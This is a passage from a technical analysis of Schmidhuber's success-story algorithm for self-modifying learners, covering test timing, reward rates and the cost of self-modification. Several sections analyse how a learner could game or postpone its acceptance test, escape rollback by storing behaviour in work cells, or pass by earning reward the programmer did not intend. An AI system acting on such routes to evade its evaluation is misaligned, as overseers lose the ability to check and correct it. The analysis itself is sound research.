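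How long an effect lasts in the environment depends on the task. In the array-filling task, the environment reset all 30 variables to zero every 1,000 steps, so wrong numbers left by a rejected change could not last long. In the maze, the agent stayed wherever the rejected behaviour had taken it. A learner without self-modification needed more than 12,000 steps on average to get from the start to the goal, so recovering from a bad position could take a long time. That time also counts against older changes that did not cause the problem.

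These effects can also be useful. A learner may leave information in its surroundings for later, a practice the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling called "writing on the walls". Schmidhuber also expected that the test might encourage learners to develop their own ways to reverse harmful effects, because doing so would raise their reward. That is plausible, but he gives no example from his experiments.

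In the more computationally intensive design in *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, the program records the learner's experiences in a buffer and uses them to train a neural network. If SSA rejects a policy, the experiences gathered under that policy stay in the buffer and can still affect the network.

The same gap would allow a learner to store its behaviour in work cells, where SSA cannot restore it. A conditional jump compares the numbers in two work cells and moves the pointer depending on the result. With enough of these jumps in its program cells, a learner could change its behaviour by writing different numbers into its work cells, without changing a probability, so nothing would go onto the stack. Because the language is universal, the learner could in principle use its program cells to interpret a second program stored entirely in work cells, and do all its further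 learning there. The test would still count the resulting reward. But if reward fell, SSA could only undo probability changes, and might have to go back as far as the ones that made the interpreter possible.

None of the papers reports a learner that did this, and the probability floor makes it difficult. Even with every probability at its ceiling of 0.982, 40 draws in a row have less than a 50% chance of all going as intended. Each instruction takes up to four draws, so a long interpreter would often go wrong.

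### Influence through rewards and teachers

The learner can always influence the test by earning more reward. The test uses only total reward, so any behaviour that raises the total fast enough will pass, whether or not the programmer intended it. In the array-filling task, the environment checked the variables once every 1,000 steps. A learner that filled them with nonsense between checks would have earned just as much. The user decides how to translate a task into rewards, and SSA cannot correct a poor translation.

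The extra reward doesn't have to come from the learner's own improvement either. Schmidhuber and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents had to fetch keys and open doors for each other. The agent that touched the goal received 5 units of reward and its partner received 3. If one agent got better at reaching the goal, its partner's reward rate also rose, which made the partner's recent changes more likely to pass.

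Schmidhuber discussed three ways a human teacher could intervene. The mildest is to give the learner information, such as a signal that the task has changed. This does not directly affect the test. The learner must first discover that the signal is worth using, much as children have to learn what their parents' voices mean.

The teacher could also change the rewards, which affects the test immediately. In an invented example, a learner earns 10 units every 1,000 steps and has 50 units at step 5,000. It stores a checkpoint there, with none below it, and then makes some changes that have no effect on its behaviour. At the same moment, the teacher doubles all rewards. When the test is called at step 10,000, the reward rate since step 5,000 is 0.02 per step and the lifetime average is 0.015, so the useless changes pass.

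If the teacher had halved the rewards instead, the rate since step 5,000 would be 0.005, against a lifetime average of 0.0075. SSA would undo the changes, which is harmless here because they did nothing. But it would also undo useful changes that raised reward by less than 50%. The next group of changes would also have to beat an average that the learner had earned largely under the more generous rule.

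The most direct intervention is to block SSA from undoing certain changes, which Schmidhuber saw as a way to give the learner additional prior knowledge. However, the success-story criterion may then no longer hold. In the worked example from the previous section, SSA undid the changes from steps 200 to 300 at step 600. If a teacher had protected those changes, they would have remained because a person approved of them. The reward rate since step 200 would have been 0.15, lower than the rate of 0.16 since step 100, so the criterion would have failed. Schmidhuber does not explain how SSA should judge newer changes against protected changes that no longer meet the criterion.

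Schmidhuber treats a teacher who works through inputs and rewards as part of the learner's environment, which the learner can act on. If the learner's behaviour affects what the teacher decides to reward or protect, the learner can influence the test indirectly, and no restriction on its instructions would prevent this. Schmidhuber does not discuss this consequence.

### Protection through missing instructions

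In their 1997 book chapter, Schmidhuber and colleagues define the policy in a way that excludes the test, but this definition can't prevent an instruction from overwriting the test. The test is safe because the list of instructions includes none that can overwrite it.

In the 1994 machine, no instruction writes to the reward total, the clock or the comparison rule. IncP and DecP trigger new stack entries, but the program fills them in, so the learner cannot enter a false time or reward. The learner can only run sequences of these instructions, and no sequence can alter the test because no single instruction can.

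However much the learner has learned, it has no instruction for setting R(t). The language's universality doesn't change this, because universality concerns only what the learner can compute and write into its work cells. A sophisticated learner might calculate the exact total it needed to pass, but it still couldn't write that number into R(t).

The protection depends on the software working correctly. The 1994 program was written in C, which does not prevent a program from writing past the end of an array, so the machine's own syntax checks have to keep each write within the work cells. A mistake in those checks could let a write reach whatever the program stored next to those cells.

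What the learner could reach also depends on which instructions the programmer includes. Schmidhuber and colleagues write that "actions can be almost anything" and suggest a neural network algorithm or a Bayesian analysis of past events. Schmidhuber had earlier proposed statistical classifiers and logic programs. His one general condition was that the language should be able to compute whatever the hardware can compute, at roughly the same speed. This condition does not restrict what an instruction may overwrite.

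Neither paper explicitly forbids an instruction that writes to the reward total or the stack. The 1997 procedure implies a limit, because it provides for actions that change the environment, the learner's internal state or the policy, and adding to R(t) directly is none of these. But a programmer who took "almost anything" literally could include such an instruction, and the learner could then satisfy the test without earning any reward. The protection therefore depends on the instruction set, and the programmer has to check it again whenever an instruction is added.

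The algorithms that researchers used in practice did not give the learner access to the test. With adaptive Levin search, the candidate programs could only walk, turn and jump between their own instructions, so they could not write to storage. When a program reached a goal, the procedure surrounding the search issued the reward, and a fixed routine then adjusted the probabilities.

As printed, that routine lacks one of the 1994 machine's safeguards, the probability floor, which was built into IncP and DecP and was never part of SSA. Each time the routine strengthens one instruction in a program position, it multiplies the probabilities of the others by a fixed factor. At a learning rate of 0.45, which worked best in one of the maze conditions, ten such updates in a row reduce a probability from 1/9 to about 0.0003. The probability never reaches zero, but it can fall well below the 1994 learner's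 minimum.

A plugged-in algorithm can also weaken SSA without altering the test. For example, in *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, SSA has no saved copy of the neural network to restore if the reward rates show that training did harm. A programmer who adds an instruction therefore needs to check that it cannot write to the test's data and that the stack records every lasting change it makes to the learner.

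The original instruction list already contained one partial exception, EndSelfMod, which gave the learner some control over when SSA compared the rates. The instruction could not change the reward total, the clock or the comparison rule.

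## The learner's control over when it is tested

The learner chose when the test took place by executing EndSelfMod, although it could influence almost nothing else in the test. Schmidhuber had two reasons in 1994 for giving it this control.

The learner controls when it is tested partly because rewards may arrive far apart, and the programmer usually doesn't know how far. Suppose SSA tested each change after a fixed 500 steps in a task that gives a reward every 1,000 steps. It would undo about half of all changes before any reward had arrived. A fixed wait of 100,000 steps would suit this task better, but harmful changes would stay in force for much longer. Schmidhuber wanted the learner to learn how long to wait for a first reward. In 1997, Schmidhuber and colleagues wrote that unknown reward delays leave "no a priori good way" of triggering the test.

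The other reason is that two changes may increase reward only in combination. In the array-filling task, the Write instruction copies a number into one of the variables. Variable 0 starts every round at zero, which is already its correct value. A change that makes Write more likely can therefore reduce reward by overwriting variable 0, until another change makes suitable arguments likely in the cells that follow. A test between the two changes would undo the first.

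### EndSelfMod in 1994

The 1994 machine tests none of the changes on its stack during a self-modification sequence. If an old change stops helping while a new sequence is open, it stays in force until EndSelfMod. Testing then resumes and continues until the learner opens a new sequence by changing another probability.

A learner could exploit this by executing EndSelfMod just after a reward, when its recent reward rate is highest, and then making a trivial change to pause the test until the next reward. SSA would compare rates only at favourable moments. But the advantage shrinks with time. By the time the next reward is due, a sequence's rate has halved if it has collected one reward, but fallen by only 1% if it has collected 100.

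The learner cannot postpone the test indefinitely, because the probability floor also applies to EndSelfMod. If each selection has a chance of at least p of producing EndSelfMod, the chance that a sequence is still open after n selections is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, and the expected wait is at most 1/p selections. With the floor of 0.001, the expected wait is at most 1,000 selections, and the chance of waiting more than 10,000 is at most about 1 in 22,000. EndSelfMod takes no arguments, so the learner cannot block it with invalid ones. Most instructions need up to four draws, at one time step each, so 1,000 selections take roughly 4,000 steps in a life of a billion steps.

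Time spent waiting also counts in the reward rate, which SSA measures from the start of the sequence. Suppose a learner with no earlier surviving changes has earned 50 units by step 5,000 and then opens a sequence. It must earn more than 10 further units to pass a test at step 6,000, or more than 40 to pass at step 9,000. Postponing the test keeps the changes in force for longer but raises the amount the learner must earn.

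The floor that makes it hard for the learner to avoid the test also makes it hard to wait for rare rewards. In the 1994 maze task, a learner without self-modification needed 12,637 steps on average to reach the goal. With 21 equally likely instructions, a new sequence would last about 21 selections, or at most about 84 steps. If goals arrive at random at that average rate, fewer than 1% of sequences would include one, and SSA would undo the others as soon as they ended. Even if the learner had reduced EndSelfMod's probability to the floor in every cell, only about a quarter of its sequences would include a goal. These figures are rough estimates for a learner that has not yet improved.

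### The reward countdown of 1997

In 1997, Schmidhuber and colleagues gave the EndSelfMod instruction an argument, w1. When the learner executes EndSelfMod(w1), IncProb stops working and a countdown begins. Each non-zero reward lowers the count by one. When the count reaches zero, SSA runs the test and IncProb works again. They describe w1 as the number of rewards to wait for, from one to six in a language of seven instructions, but their printed procedure adds one to it.

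The learner draws w1 from a program cell like any other argument, so it could in principle learn a suitable number. Blocking IncProb also helps the test, because all the rewards that arrive during the countdown come from the same fixed policy.

EndSelfMod starts a countdown only if the learner has changed something since the last test. The next test therefore requires an IncProb, then an EndSelfMod, and then enough rewards. The probability floor of 0.001 limits the expected waits for IncProb and EndSelfMod to 1,000 selections each, but it puts no comparable limit on the wait for rewards.

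If a group of changes stops all reward, the count stops falling, and SSA can't run unless the learner happens to receive more reward. The learner can't repair the damage either, because IncProb remains blocked. Penalties are non-zero rewards and also lower the count, so a learner that keeps receiving them will reach its test.

The floor keeps every instruction possible, so a rewarding sequence will eventually occur if one exists, but this may take longer than the learner's life. In the function-learning experiment, a single Add with the right three arguments can compute x + y. Under the initial policy, roughly 1 instruction in 1,200 does this by chance. If the probabilities of Add and those three arguments had all fallen to the floor throughout the policy, the chance would be about 1 in 500 billion, while the learner's life lasted about 940 million instruction cycles. One group of changes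 would rarely do this much damage, because each IncProb raises a probability by only 15%.

A task that is too hard from the start would cause the same problem without any harmful change. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials to solve their last function, the eighth power of x + y − z. A learner that started with this function would probably execute IncProb and then EndSelfMod within its first few dozen instructions. This would freeze its policy, almost certainly for the rest of its life. In the experiment, the learner began with x + y, where chance rewards were far more common.

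If reward does return, the test counts the whole unproductive period, so SSA will probably undo the changes that caused it. After a long enough wait, SSA can also undo older changes that did no harm. The gap therefore delays the test, sometimes with serious harm, but does not make it easier to pass. A time limit on the countdown would close the gap, but the printed procedure has none.

The 1994 machine did not have this problem, because SSA compared the rates after EndSelfMod whether or not a reward had arrived. The version with adaptive Levin search avoids it too, because SSA runs after every search, and a search stops at a preset limit even if it has found nothing.

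Read literally, the 1997 procedure gives the learner another way to postpone the test. Executing EndSelfMod again during a countdown restarts it, so frequent use of the instruction could keep the count from reaching zero. The experiment suggests that the actual program ignored these repeats. At first, the learner selected EndSelfMod once in seven instructions but earned a reward only about once in 1,200, so with restarts the count would almost never have run out. Yet SSA must have run often, because only about 200 of some 500,000 changes were still on the stack at the end.

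### Whether the learner learned its timing

The most direct evidence comes from the 1994 array-filling run. When the stack held 167 surviving changes, 8 of them had altered the probability of EndSelfMod in various program cells. Schmidhuber saw such changes as examples of "learning how to learn".

The report dates the count of 167 entries to time step 8 × 10⁷, which is probably a misprint for 8 × 10⁸. The stack held 131 entries at step 4 × 10⁸, 143 at step 5 × 10⁸ and 185 at step 10⁹. Linear interpolation between the last two figures gives 167 at about step 7.9 × 10⁸. The stack is unlikely to have reached 167 much earlier and then shrunk to 131, because SSA hardly ever undid old changes in this run. The 8 changes therefore describe the learner late in the run.

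The results show that the learner could change its own timing and that some of these changes survived, but not that it learned good timing. Each cell has 19 probabilities, so if the 167 changes had been spread evenly over them, about 9 would have altered EndSelfMod. The actual number was 8, close to what chance would produce. The 5 surviving changes to IncP are stronger evidence, because they all fell in the same cell out of about 90 program cells.

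Schmidhuber also doesn't report whether the 8 changes raised or lowered the probability of EndSelfMod, or how long the learner waited before and after them. The learner's timing would have shifted even if it had never changed EndSelfMod directly, because EndSelfMod becomes less likely in a cell whenever IncP raises another instruction's probability there.

The second reason for delay is that some changes may work only in combination, and the size of the surviving sequences is relevant here. Schmidhuber expected the learner to develop sequences "of the appropriate size". At the end of the run, the 185 surviving changes belonged to 132 sequences, so at least 79 sequences contained just one change. The average had fallen from 1.8 changes per sequence after two million steps to 1.4. Most surviving sequences in this task evidently needed only one change. However, a sequence with a single change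 can stay open for thousands of steps, so its size doesn't indicate how long the learner waited.

The 1997 experiment adds little evidence about this control, because the experimenters fixed the countdown at five rewards. The learner could learn when to start it but not how long to make it. Schmidhuber and colleagues write in the abstract of their book chapter from the same year that the policy itself determines when SSA runs. This describes the design accurately but doesn't show that the learner used its control well.

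In his 2011 summary, Schmidhuber went further, claiming that SSA "automatically learns to extend self-evaluations until the collected reward statistics are reliable". The summary contains no new data, and the earlier experiments don't establish the claim. A plausible mechanism is that the learner loses good changes if tests come too early, so a change that delays EndSelfMod may lead to faster reward and survive. But the acceptance test compares only averages and ignores how much rewards vary, so it favours reliable statistics only where they happen to increase reward.

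On a more generous reading, the claim is partly true by construction, because SSA measures each surviving change over a longer period as the learner ages. This happens whatever the learner does, so it involves no learning about timing.

### Later triggers

The 2019 system in *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* returned to an instruction without an argument, endSelfMod. SSA ran the test immediately when the learner executed endSelfMod, and did not run it again until the next endSelfMod. With this system's lower floor, the expected wait was at most 2,000 selections. The basic learner had one copy of endSelfMod and 22 copies of IncP and DecP, so at first it attempted about 22 self-modifications per test, compared with 2 in the 1994 machine.

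In 2019, the learner could also fill the wait with calculations without lowering its reward rate, because only moves in the maze took up time, whereas in 1994 calculations did too. The learner still had to earn reward to pass the test.

The paper repeats the idea that the learner can learn how much time a reliable evaluation needs, because it controls how often endSelfMod runs. It presents this as a property of the design, while its analysis of the results concentrates on other things the learner acquired, such as when to rely on its neural network. It also reports a sudden peak in surviving changes at the end of each life, which it attributes to the small number of tests the latest changes had faced.

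The 2019 trigger has its own flaw, which Bossens calls the "evaluation-modification gap" in his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement learning with limited prior knowledge in long-term environments* (2020). SSA runs at endSelfMod, but the clock for the next sequence starts only at the next change, so the reward rate can fall in between without a test.

In this invented example, sequence A begins at step 100 with a total reward of 10, and sequence B begins at step 400. The learner executes endSelfMod at steps 200 and 500.

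| Step | Total reward | Lifetime rate | Rate since A began | Rate since B began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | – |
| 400 | 30 | 0.075 | 0.067 | – |
| 500 | 45 | 0.09 | 0.0875 | 0.15 |

SSA keeps A at step 200. By step 400, A's rate has fallen below the lifetime average, but B begins without a test. At step 500, SSA compares B with A and stops because B has the higher rate. A remains although its rate is still below the lifetime average, so the success-story criterion no longer holds.

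Neither earlier version allows this. The 1994 machine would have tested A after every instruction between the two sequences. The 1997 procedure starts timing the next group of changes at the test. The flaw appears when a system starts timing at the first change, as in 1994, but runs only one test per endSelfMod.

Bossens replaced the instruction with endSelfModAfterNext, which makes SSA run a test just before the next valid change. In the example, SSA would test A at step 400 and undo it before B began. However, a learner that makes no more valid changes is then never tested again. The probability floor guarantees that IncP and DecP will be selected again, but they have no effect if their arguments are unsuitable.

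In the thesis's experiments with this instruction, the self-modifying policy adjusted two settings of a neural network that chose the learner's actions. The policy ran ten instruction cycles per time step, so the learner could put off requesting a test for at most 200 time steps on average, in a life of 90 million steps. Every learner that used SSA had the new instruction, so the experiments don't show how much difference it made.

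## How time spent on self-modification counted against reward

In SSA, every step the learner spends on changing itself adds to the denominator of the reward rate, whether or not the step brings any reward. This includes the time it takes to work out a change, try it and, if it fails, undo it. SSA has no separate penalty for self-modification. In 1994, Schmidhuber stated the principle in its broadest form, which was that the reward rate takes into account all the computing time that learning requires, including the time for evaluation. He and later experimenters counted only part of this time in practice.

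### How long a change takes to pay for itself

The formula below follows from the acceptance test but does not appear in the papers. Suppose the learner earned reward at a steady rate ρ between the last two checkpoints. After the latest checkpoint, it spends L steps working out a change and earns no reward during them. Once the change takes effect, the learner earns reward at a steady rate r, higher than ρ.

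After s further steps, the learner has earned rs units of reward in L + s steps. The acceptance test is equivalent to comparing this rate with the rate between the two checkpoints, so the change passes if

rs / (L + s) > ρ.

Multiplying out gives s(r − ρ) > ρL, and therefore

s > ρL / (r − ρ).

At the old rate ρ, the learner would have earned ρL units of reward during the L steps it spent on self-modification. After the change, it earns r − ρ extra units per step. The change passes the test when the total extra reward exceeds ρL.

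With ρ = 0.2 and L = 50, the learner gives up 10 units of reward. It needs more than 200 further steps to make up for them if the new rate is 0.25, and more than 50 if the new rate is 0.4. The table shows the reward rate since the checkpoint at different moments. A change survives only if this rate is above 0.2.

| Steps since the change took effect | New rate 0.25 | New rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.083 | 0.133 |
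| 50 | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.167 | 0.267 |
| 200 | 0.200 | 0.320 |
| 300 | 0.214 | 0.343 |

If SSA runs the test after 100 steps, it undoes the first change, even though the new policy earns 25% more than the old one. At 200 steps the rates are equal, which also fails the test.

Undoing the change at that point is a poor decision in one respect, because the 50 steps can't be recovered and the new policy would earn more than the old one from then on. But SSA can't separate the time spent working out a change from the time spent using it.

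Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by ρ gives s > L / (r/ρ − 1), so the waiting time depends only on L and the percentage improvement. A change that doubles the reward rate makes up for the time spent computing it in L steps, and one that raises the rate by 5% needs 20 times L. This makes changes that take long to compute harder to justify as the learner improves. By the end of the 1994 maze run, the average trip from start to goal took about 80 steps. Saving 4 of them would raise the reward rate by about 5%, so a change that took 50 steps to compute would need about 950 further steps, or 12 to 13 trips, to make up for that time. Because rewards arrive one at a time, not in a steady flow, the exact waiting time also depends on when the next one comes.

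A change can also come too late in the learner's life. If no more than ρL / (r − ρ) steps remain once it takes effect, the learner cannot gain from it overall. SSA does not prevent such changes, because it evaluates a change only after the learner has made it. The Gödel machine, a later self-improving design described in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, evaluates a change by the reward expected from the current cycle onwards, so a time-consuming change late in life would have a low value before the machine made it.

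### Which changes pay for lost time

SSA measures every reward rate up to the present, so an unrewarded step counts against every group of changes still on the stack. Schmidhuber pointed out that the surviving sequences had kept passing the test even though the time for computing and testing later sequences counted against them. An early change that makes IncP more likely has to make up for the time spent on the extra changes it leads to, but the reward they bring also counts toward its rate.

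When SSA undoes a change, it restores the old probabilities, but the time spent still counts in the reward rate. Suppose a learner earns 0.2 units per step except when it is modifying itself, and spends 50 of every 250 steps on changes that SSA then undoes. It earns 40 units every 250 steps, or 0.16 per step. It then makes a change whose only effect is to make IncP and DecP rarer, so that it wastes only 10 of every 250 steps. Its rate rises to 0.192 and the change passes. A change that reduces self-modification can therefore pass the test without any rule about how much self-modification is acceptable.

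A drawback of the same arithmetic is that failed changes make the test easier for the next change. The time a learner wastes on them counts against older changes and lowers the reward rate that the next change has to beat, but it doesn't count against the next change itself, whose measured time starts later.

### How undoing can cause more undoing

Restoring old values also takes time, and in a close case this can make an older sequence of changes fail. Suppose the 1994 version is at step 1,000 with a total reward of 200. The oldest surviving sequence began at step 900, when the total was 179.9. A newer sequence, which changed one program cell, has just failed.

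At step 1,000, the older sequence would pass the test. It has earned 20.1 units in 100 steps, a rate of 0.201, and the lifetime average is 0.200. But SSA needs one step to restore the cell changed by the newer sequence, and no reward arrives during that step. At step 1,001, the older sequence's rate is 20.1/101, or about 0.1990, which is below the lifetime average of 200/1,001, or about 0.1998, so SSA undoes the older sequence too.

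The extra step lowers both rates, but it lowers the older sequence's rate more because it adds 1% to a period of 100 steps and only 0.1% to a period of 1,000. With more sequences on the stack, the time spent undoing this one would count against the next one down, and so on.

In the 1994 experiments the effect must have been small. The stack held 185 saved distributions at the end of the array-filling run, so SSA could have restored them all in 185 steps, less than a fifth of the time between two rewards. Since SSA ran the test after almost every instruction, a sequence that passed so narrowly would soon have failed anyway unless a reward arrived.

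The 1997 procedure reads the clock again after SSA undoes each group, so the same chain of failures can happen if the clock counts the time spent restoring.

### What the experimenters counted as time

The experiments used four different clocks.

| Experiment | What took time | What was free |
|---|---|---|
| 1994, array-filling and maze | Each operation over all the probabilities in a program cell | Everything else, including arithmetic and SSA's comparisons |
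| 1997, maze with adaptive Levin search | Forward steps and rotations | Jumps, in the reported results |
| 1997, function learning | Instruction cycles | Extra work within a cycle |
| 2019, maze | Moves | All computation |

Under the 1994 rule, selecting an instruction takes one step, and so does selecting each argument. A move north in the maze has no arguments, so it takes one step. Add has three arguments, so it takes four steps; the addition itself adds no steps. A successful IncP takes an estimated seven steps: four to select it and its arguments, one to recalculate the distribution, one to save the old distribution and one to restore it if the change fails. Schmidhuber does not list the recalculation separately, but it involves every probability in the cell.

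Schmidhuber adopted this "somewhat unelegant" rule because direct measurements of processor time had proved unreliable. He meant the number of steps to be roughly proportional to real computing time. A workstation of the period took about half a day to run a billion steps, which is roughly 23,000 steps per second.

The approximation works only if every instruction runs quickly, but Schmidhuber also suggested giving the learner complex instructions, such as neural network learning algorithms. Taken literally, the 1994 rule would count only a few steps for selecting such an instruction, even if it then ran for an hour. The programmer would have to add the running time to the count.

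In the 1997 maze experiments, Schmidhuber and colleagues added up the forward steps and rotations of all the programs that Levin search tried, including those that failed. A change to the probabilities could make up for the time spent on it only by shortening later searches or leading them to shorter paths, which earned more reward. The search also counted one step per jump so that it could stop programs in endless loops. The reported results omit these steps on the grounds that a real robot would take far longer to move than to execute a jump.

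This clock measured time spent on the search, but apparently not time spent adjusting the probabilities or running SSA itself. If so, the time SSA took to restore old values could not have set off a chain of failures. The omission probably made little difference to the totals, because a hard search took millions of steps while an adjustment changed only a few probability distributions.

The paper gives the learner's lifetime in the function-learning experiment in instruction cycles. In one cycle, the learner selects an instruction and its arguments and executes it. An IncProb therefore took as long as an Add, and the paper mentions no extra time for saving or restoring probabilities. Self-modification took less time relative to other instructions than in 1994, when a failed change took nearly twice as long as an addition.

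*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* no longer counted computation time when measuring reward rates, which made the results easier to interpret and to compare with standard reinforcement learning. On the difficult mazes, every learner had a lifetime of 80 million steps. Most runs of the self-modifying learners took 20 to 60 hours on a supercomputer, but runs of the design that trained a recurrent neural network took 20 to 25 days. SSA could not count any of that extra time when evaluating the modifications that caused it. The paper predicts that its approach will suit real-time environments because earlier work with SSA had optimised real-time performance, but that reasoning requires a clock that includes computation.

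No experiment counted memory use against the learner's reward. In the 1994 machine, a program that used every work cell was penalized no more than one that used three. The stack also took up memory. Each entry held 19 probabilities and four other numbers, so 185 entries held 4,255 numbers. Schmidhuber expected the storage needed for old distributions to stay small because few changes survive for long.

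The time the experimenters spent searching for good settings also did not count against the learner in the reported run. For the 1997 maze, they tried 95 learning rates from 0.01 to 0.95, each in separate runs, and reported results for the best ones.

### The contrast with Q-learning

Standard Q-learning tries to maximise the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the one after that, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The exponents count actions and not computing time. Suppose one learner takes a millisecond to update its estimates after each action and another takes a minute. If they choose the same actions and receive the same rewards, Q-learning's objective rates them equally. On a clock that includes computation, the second learner has a far lower reward rate.

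Ignoring computing time is reasonable when the environment waits for the learner, as in a board game, but less reasonable when the learner has a limited lifetime.

Schmidhuber and colleagues noted that SSA can include Q-learning among the learner's instructions. The time Q-learning takes then counts like the time for any other instruction, provided the clock includes it. When they compared Levin search with Q-learning in a large maze, however, they counted steps, which apparently left out the time Q-learning needed to update its estimates.

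Earlier research on bandit problems had also accounted for the resources that learning uses. In these problems, a gambler with limited money has to find out which machines pay best, and every trial uses up some of the money. Schmidhuber and colleagues cited this work but considered its theorems too narrow for a learner whose early changes affect how it learns later.

### How often the learners changed themselves

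If self-modification takes time, a successful learner might be expected to modify itself less once it has little left to gain. The 1994 array-filling run provides the most detailed figures. The last column uses the estimate of seven steps per change.

| Period | Changes per million steps | Estimated share of time |
|---|---|---|
| First million steps | 36,729 | 26% |
| Second million steps | 9,045 | 6% |
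| After 10 million steps | About 4,000 | 3% |
| After 400 million steps | Up to 6,600 | 5% |

Schmidhuber wrote that the learner "soon preferred" to make fewer changes. The number of changes in the first million steps is high even for a random policy. On average, the starting policy chooses IncP or DecP in 2 of every 19 selections, and a selection takes about 3.2 steps, so a million steps would contain at most about 33,000 attempts. Many of these would have no effect, because the amount must lie between 1 and 99 and all work cells start at zero. The learner must therefore have made IncP or DecP more likely for part of the first million steps, perhaps by accident, before the number of changes fell.

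The time spent on self-modification could explain some of the fall. If self-modification took about a quarter of the learner's time, reducing it would have freed many steps for writing variables. But rewards came on a fixed schedule, so a step spent on self-modification reduced reward only if it kept a correct variable from being in place at the next check. A loop of Write, Inc and a jump takes seven steps per variable, which is enough to fill the whole array in about 200 steps. The real learner was much less efficient, but as it improved, extra time did less to increase its reward.

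The number of changes could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to time. Most random changes to a good policy make it worse, so a learner that makes fewer of them would earn more reward even if changes took no time. Whenever IncP raises the probability of Write in a cell, it also lowers the probabilities of IncP and DecP there. As more probabilities approach the floor, more attempted changes have no effect.

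The later rise to 6,600 changes per million steps is difficult to explain as a response to the time self-modification took. The average reward had nearly doubled since the ten-million-step mark, from 10.5 to 19.3, so if anything the learner gave up more reward by losing time. It may have found more useful ways to change itself, or the rise may have been chance. The maze task would have been a better test of whether the learner responded to lost time, because every extra step there delayed the next reward, but Schmidhuber gives no comparable figures for it.

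In the 1997 function-learning experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues plotted how many IncProb instructions the learner executed in each million cycles. The number rose sharply soon after the start and fell considerably near the end. They thought that more frequent self-modification was useful at first, and that the learner later learned there was little left to learn. The break-even formula predicts the same pattern, since large percentage gains are easier to find early. They said the plot gives only "a vague idea" of what was happening.

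The time spent on self-modification can hardly have caused the fall, because there was so little of it. The learner made about 500,000 changes in about 940 million cycles, or one every 1,900 cycles. Stopping altogether would have saved only about 0.05% of its time. A better explanation is the final policy, which made the most useful instructions so probable that IncProb's probability was left near the minimum.

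The rise may have come partly from the reward countdown. Rewards were so rare at first that the countdown blocked IncProb for thousands of cycles at a time. As rewards became more frequent, the blocks became shorter, so more IncProb instructions could take effect even if the learner selected them no more often.

This explanation assumes that the plot leaves out blocked instructions, and the reported total suggests that it does. With a probability floor of 0.001, the learner would have selected IncProb at least about 940,000 times in its life, well above the 500,000 changes that Schmidhuber and colleagues report.

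An experimenter could test whether learners respond to the time self-modification takes by running the same learner with different settings, such as one time step per change in some runs and a hundred in others, and comparing how often it changed itself. None of these papers reports such an experiment. The learners in *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* changed themselves without using any time, but they had different instructions, and the paper's figures cover only the changes that survived.

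## What surviving the test proves about a change

When a change survives a test call, SSA guarantees only that reward has come faster between the change and the latest test call. It does not guarantee that the change caused the improvement or that the improvement will last.

This guarantee covers only average reward rates since past checkpoints, not the learner's current rate. A change can therefore survive while the learner is earning reward more slowly than it did before the change, as in the worked example.

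In 1994, Schmidhuber stressed that the guarantee holds in any environment. It holds because SSA removes every checkpoint that would break the rising order of reward rates. For the same reason, one can infer little about the environment or the learner from the guarantee. SSA can extract a rising series from any record of rewards, even pure noise, though the series sometimes shrinks to a single checkpoint.

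### Why faster reward does not identify the cause

Schmidhuber distinguished "usefulness" from "true usefulness". A self-modification that meets his definition of "useful" may not have caused the faster reward, and the learner never has proof that it did. The faster reward may have been due to chance, and the modification may later prove harmful. An observer who knew everything about the environment could recognise such cases, but the learner has only its own experience. Schmidhuber remarked that someone might be punished tomorrow for scratching an ear ten years ago and would generally have no chance of discovering the connection.

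The learner has only one life, so it cannot measure how much reward it would have earned without the change. Anything else that raises reward, such as a more generous teacher, therefore counts in the change's favour.

A later improvement can also hide the harm done by an earlier change. In an invented example, a learner receives 0.1 units of reward per step until step 1,000, when SSA stores a checkpoint. The learner then makes change A, which cuts its expected reward by a fifth. By luck it collects 12 units in the next 100 steps, so A passes the test at step 1,100. The learner then makes change B, which would have raised its rate to 0.2 without A, but with A in force the rate is only 0.16.

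At step 2,100, the reward rate since B is 0.16, the rate since A is about 0.156, and the lifetime average is about 0.13, so both changes pass. As long as the learner keeps earning 0.16 units per step, A will keep passing, even though it reduces the learner's reward by 0.04 units at every step. SSA can't remove A without first removing B.

Schmidhuber discussed such cases in 1994 and did not consider them catastrophic. He expected that when a useless or harmful change looked useful, it would typically be because later, truly useful changes had outweighed it. The learner could also still reverse the change. In the example, reversing A would raise the rate from 0.16 to 0.2 and so pass the test, but SSA gives the learner no sign that anything is wrong.

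Schmidhuber and colleagues exclude improvement by luck from their definition of learning to learn. The definition applies to whole algorithms, which must measure how early learning affects later learning and use those measurements to select learning strategies. SSA meets this condition, but an individual change can still survive the test by luck.

### The assumption that a gain will last

Any decision to keep a change involves a prediction. In SSA, the prediction is that changes which have survived all previous test calls will remain useful. Schmidhuber and colleagues call this SSA's generalisation assumption. SSA relies on it only until the next call, when each surviving change has to pass again. The learner can act on this assumption without a model of the environment.

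How quickly SSA can correct a wrong prediction depends on how well the change did before. Suppose a learner earned ρ units per step before its latest surviving change and r units per step for L steps after it. Then the task shifts, and the rate falls to q, which is below ρ. After s steps at the lower rate, the change still passes if

(rL + qs) / (L + s) > ρ,

which means that

s < L(r − ρ) / (ρ − q).

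With ρ = 0.2, r = 0.3 and L = 10,000, if the reward rate falls to 0.1, the change stays in place for almost 10,000 more steps. If the rate falls only to 0.19, the change can stay for almost 100,000. This formula, which is not in the papers, shows that a change that has helped for a long time can stay in place long after it stops helping, especially if the later harm is mild.

In response to the problem of shifting tasks, Schmidhuber argued that a learner that can't recognise a shift has no better option than to keep whatever has led to the best overall results so far. This is a reasonable defence of SSA as a default, but it doesn't make the overall record a good guide after a shift. A method that gave recent rewards more weight would react sooner, but a short run of bad luck would also mislead it more easily.

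In 1997, Schmidhuber and colleagues were more optimistic about regular environments. They wrote that no change is ever completely safe, but that in many such environments a useful change's chance of survival will approach certainty if it keeps contributing to faster reward. They gave no proof, and a bad later group of changes can still cause a good older group to be undone.

### How many useless changes survive by chance

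A simple way to judge how much survival proves is to count how many changes survive when none of them affects the rewards. Suppose test calls are equally spaced, restoring old values takes no time, and the rewards collected between calls are independent draws from one continuous distribution.

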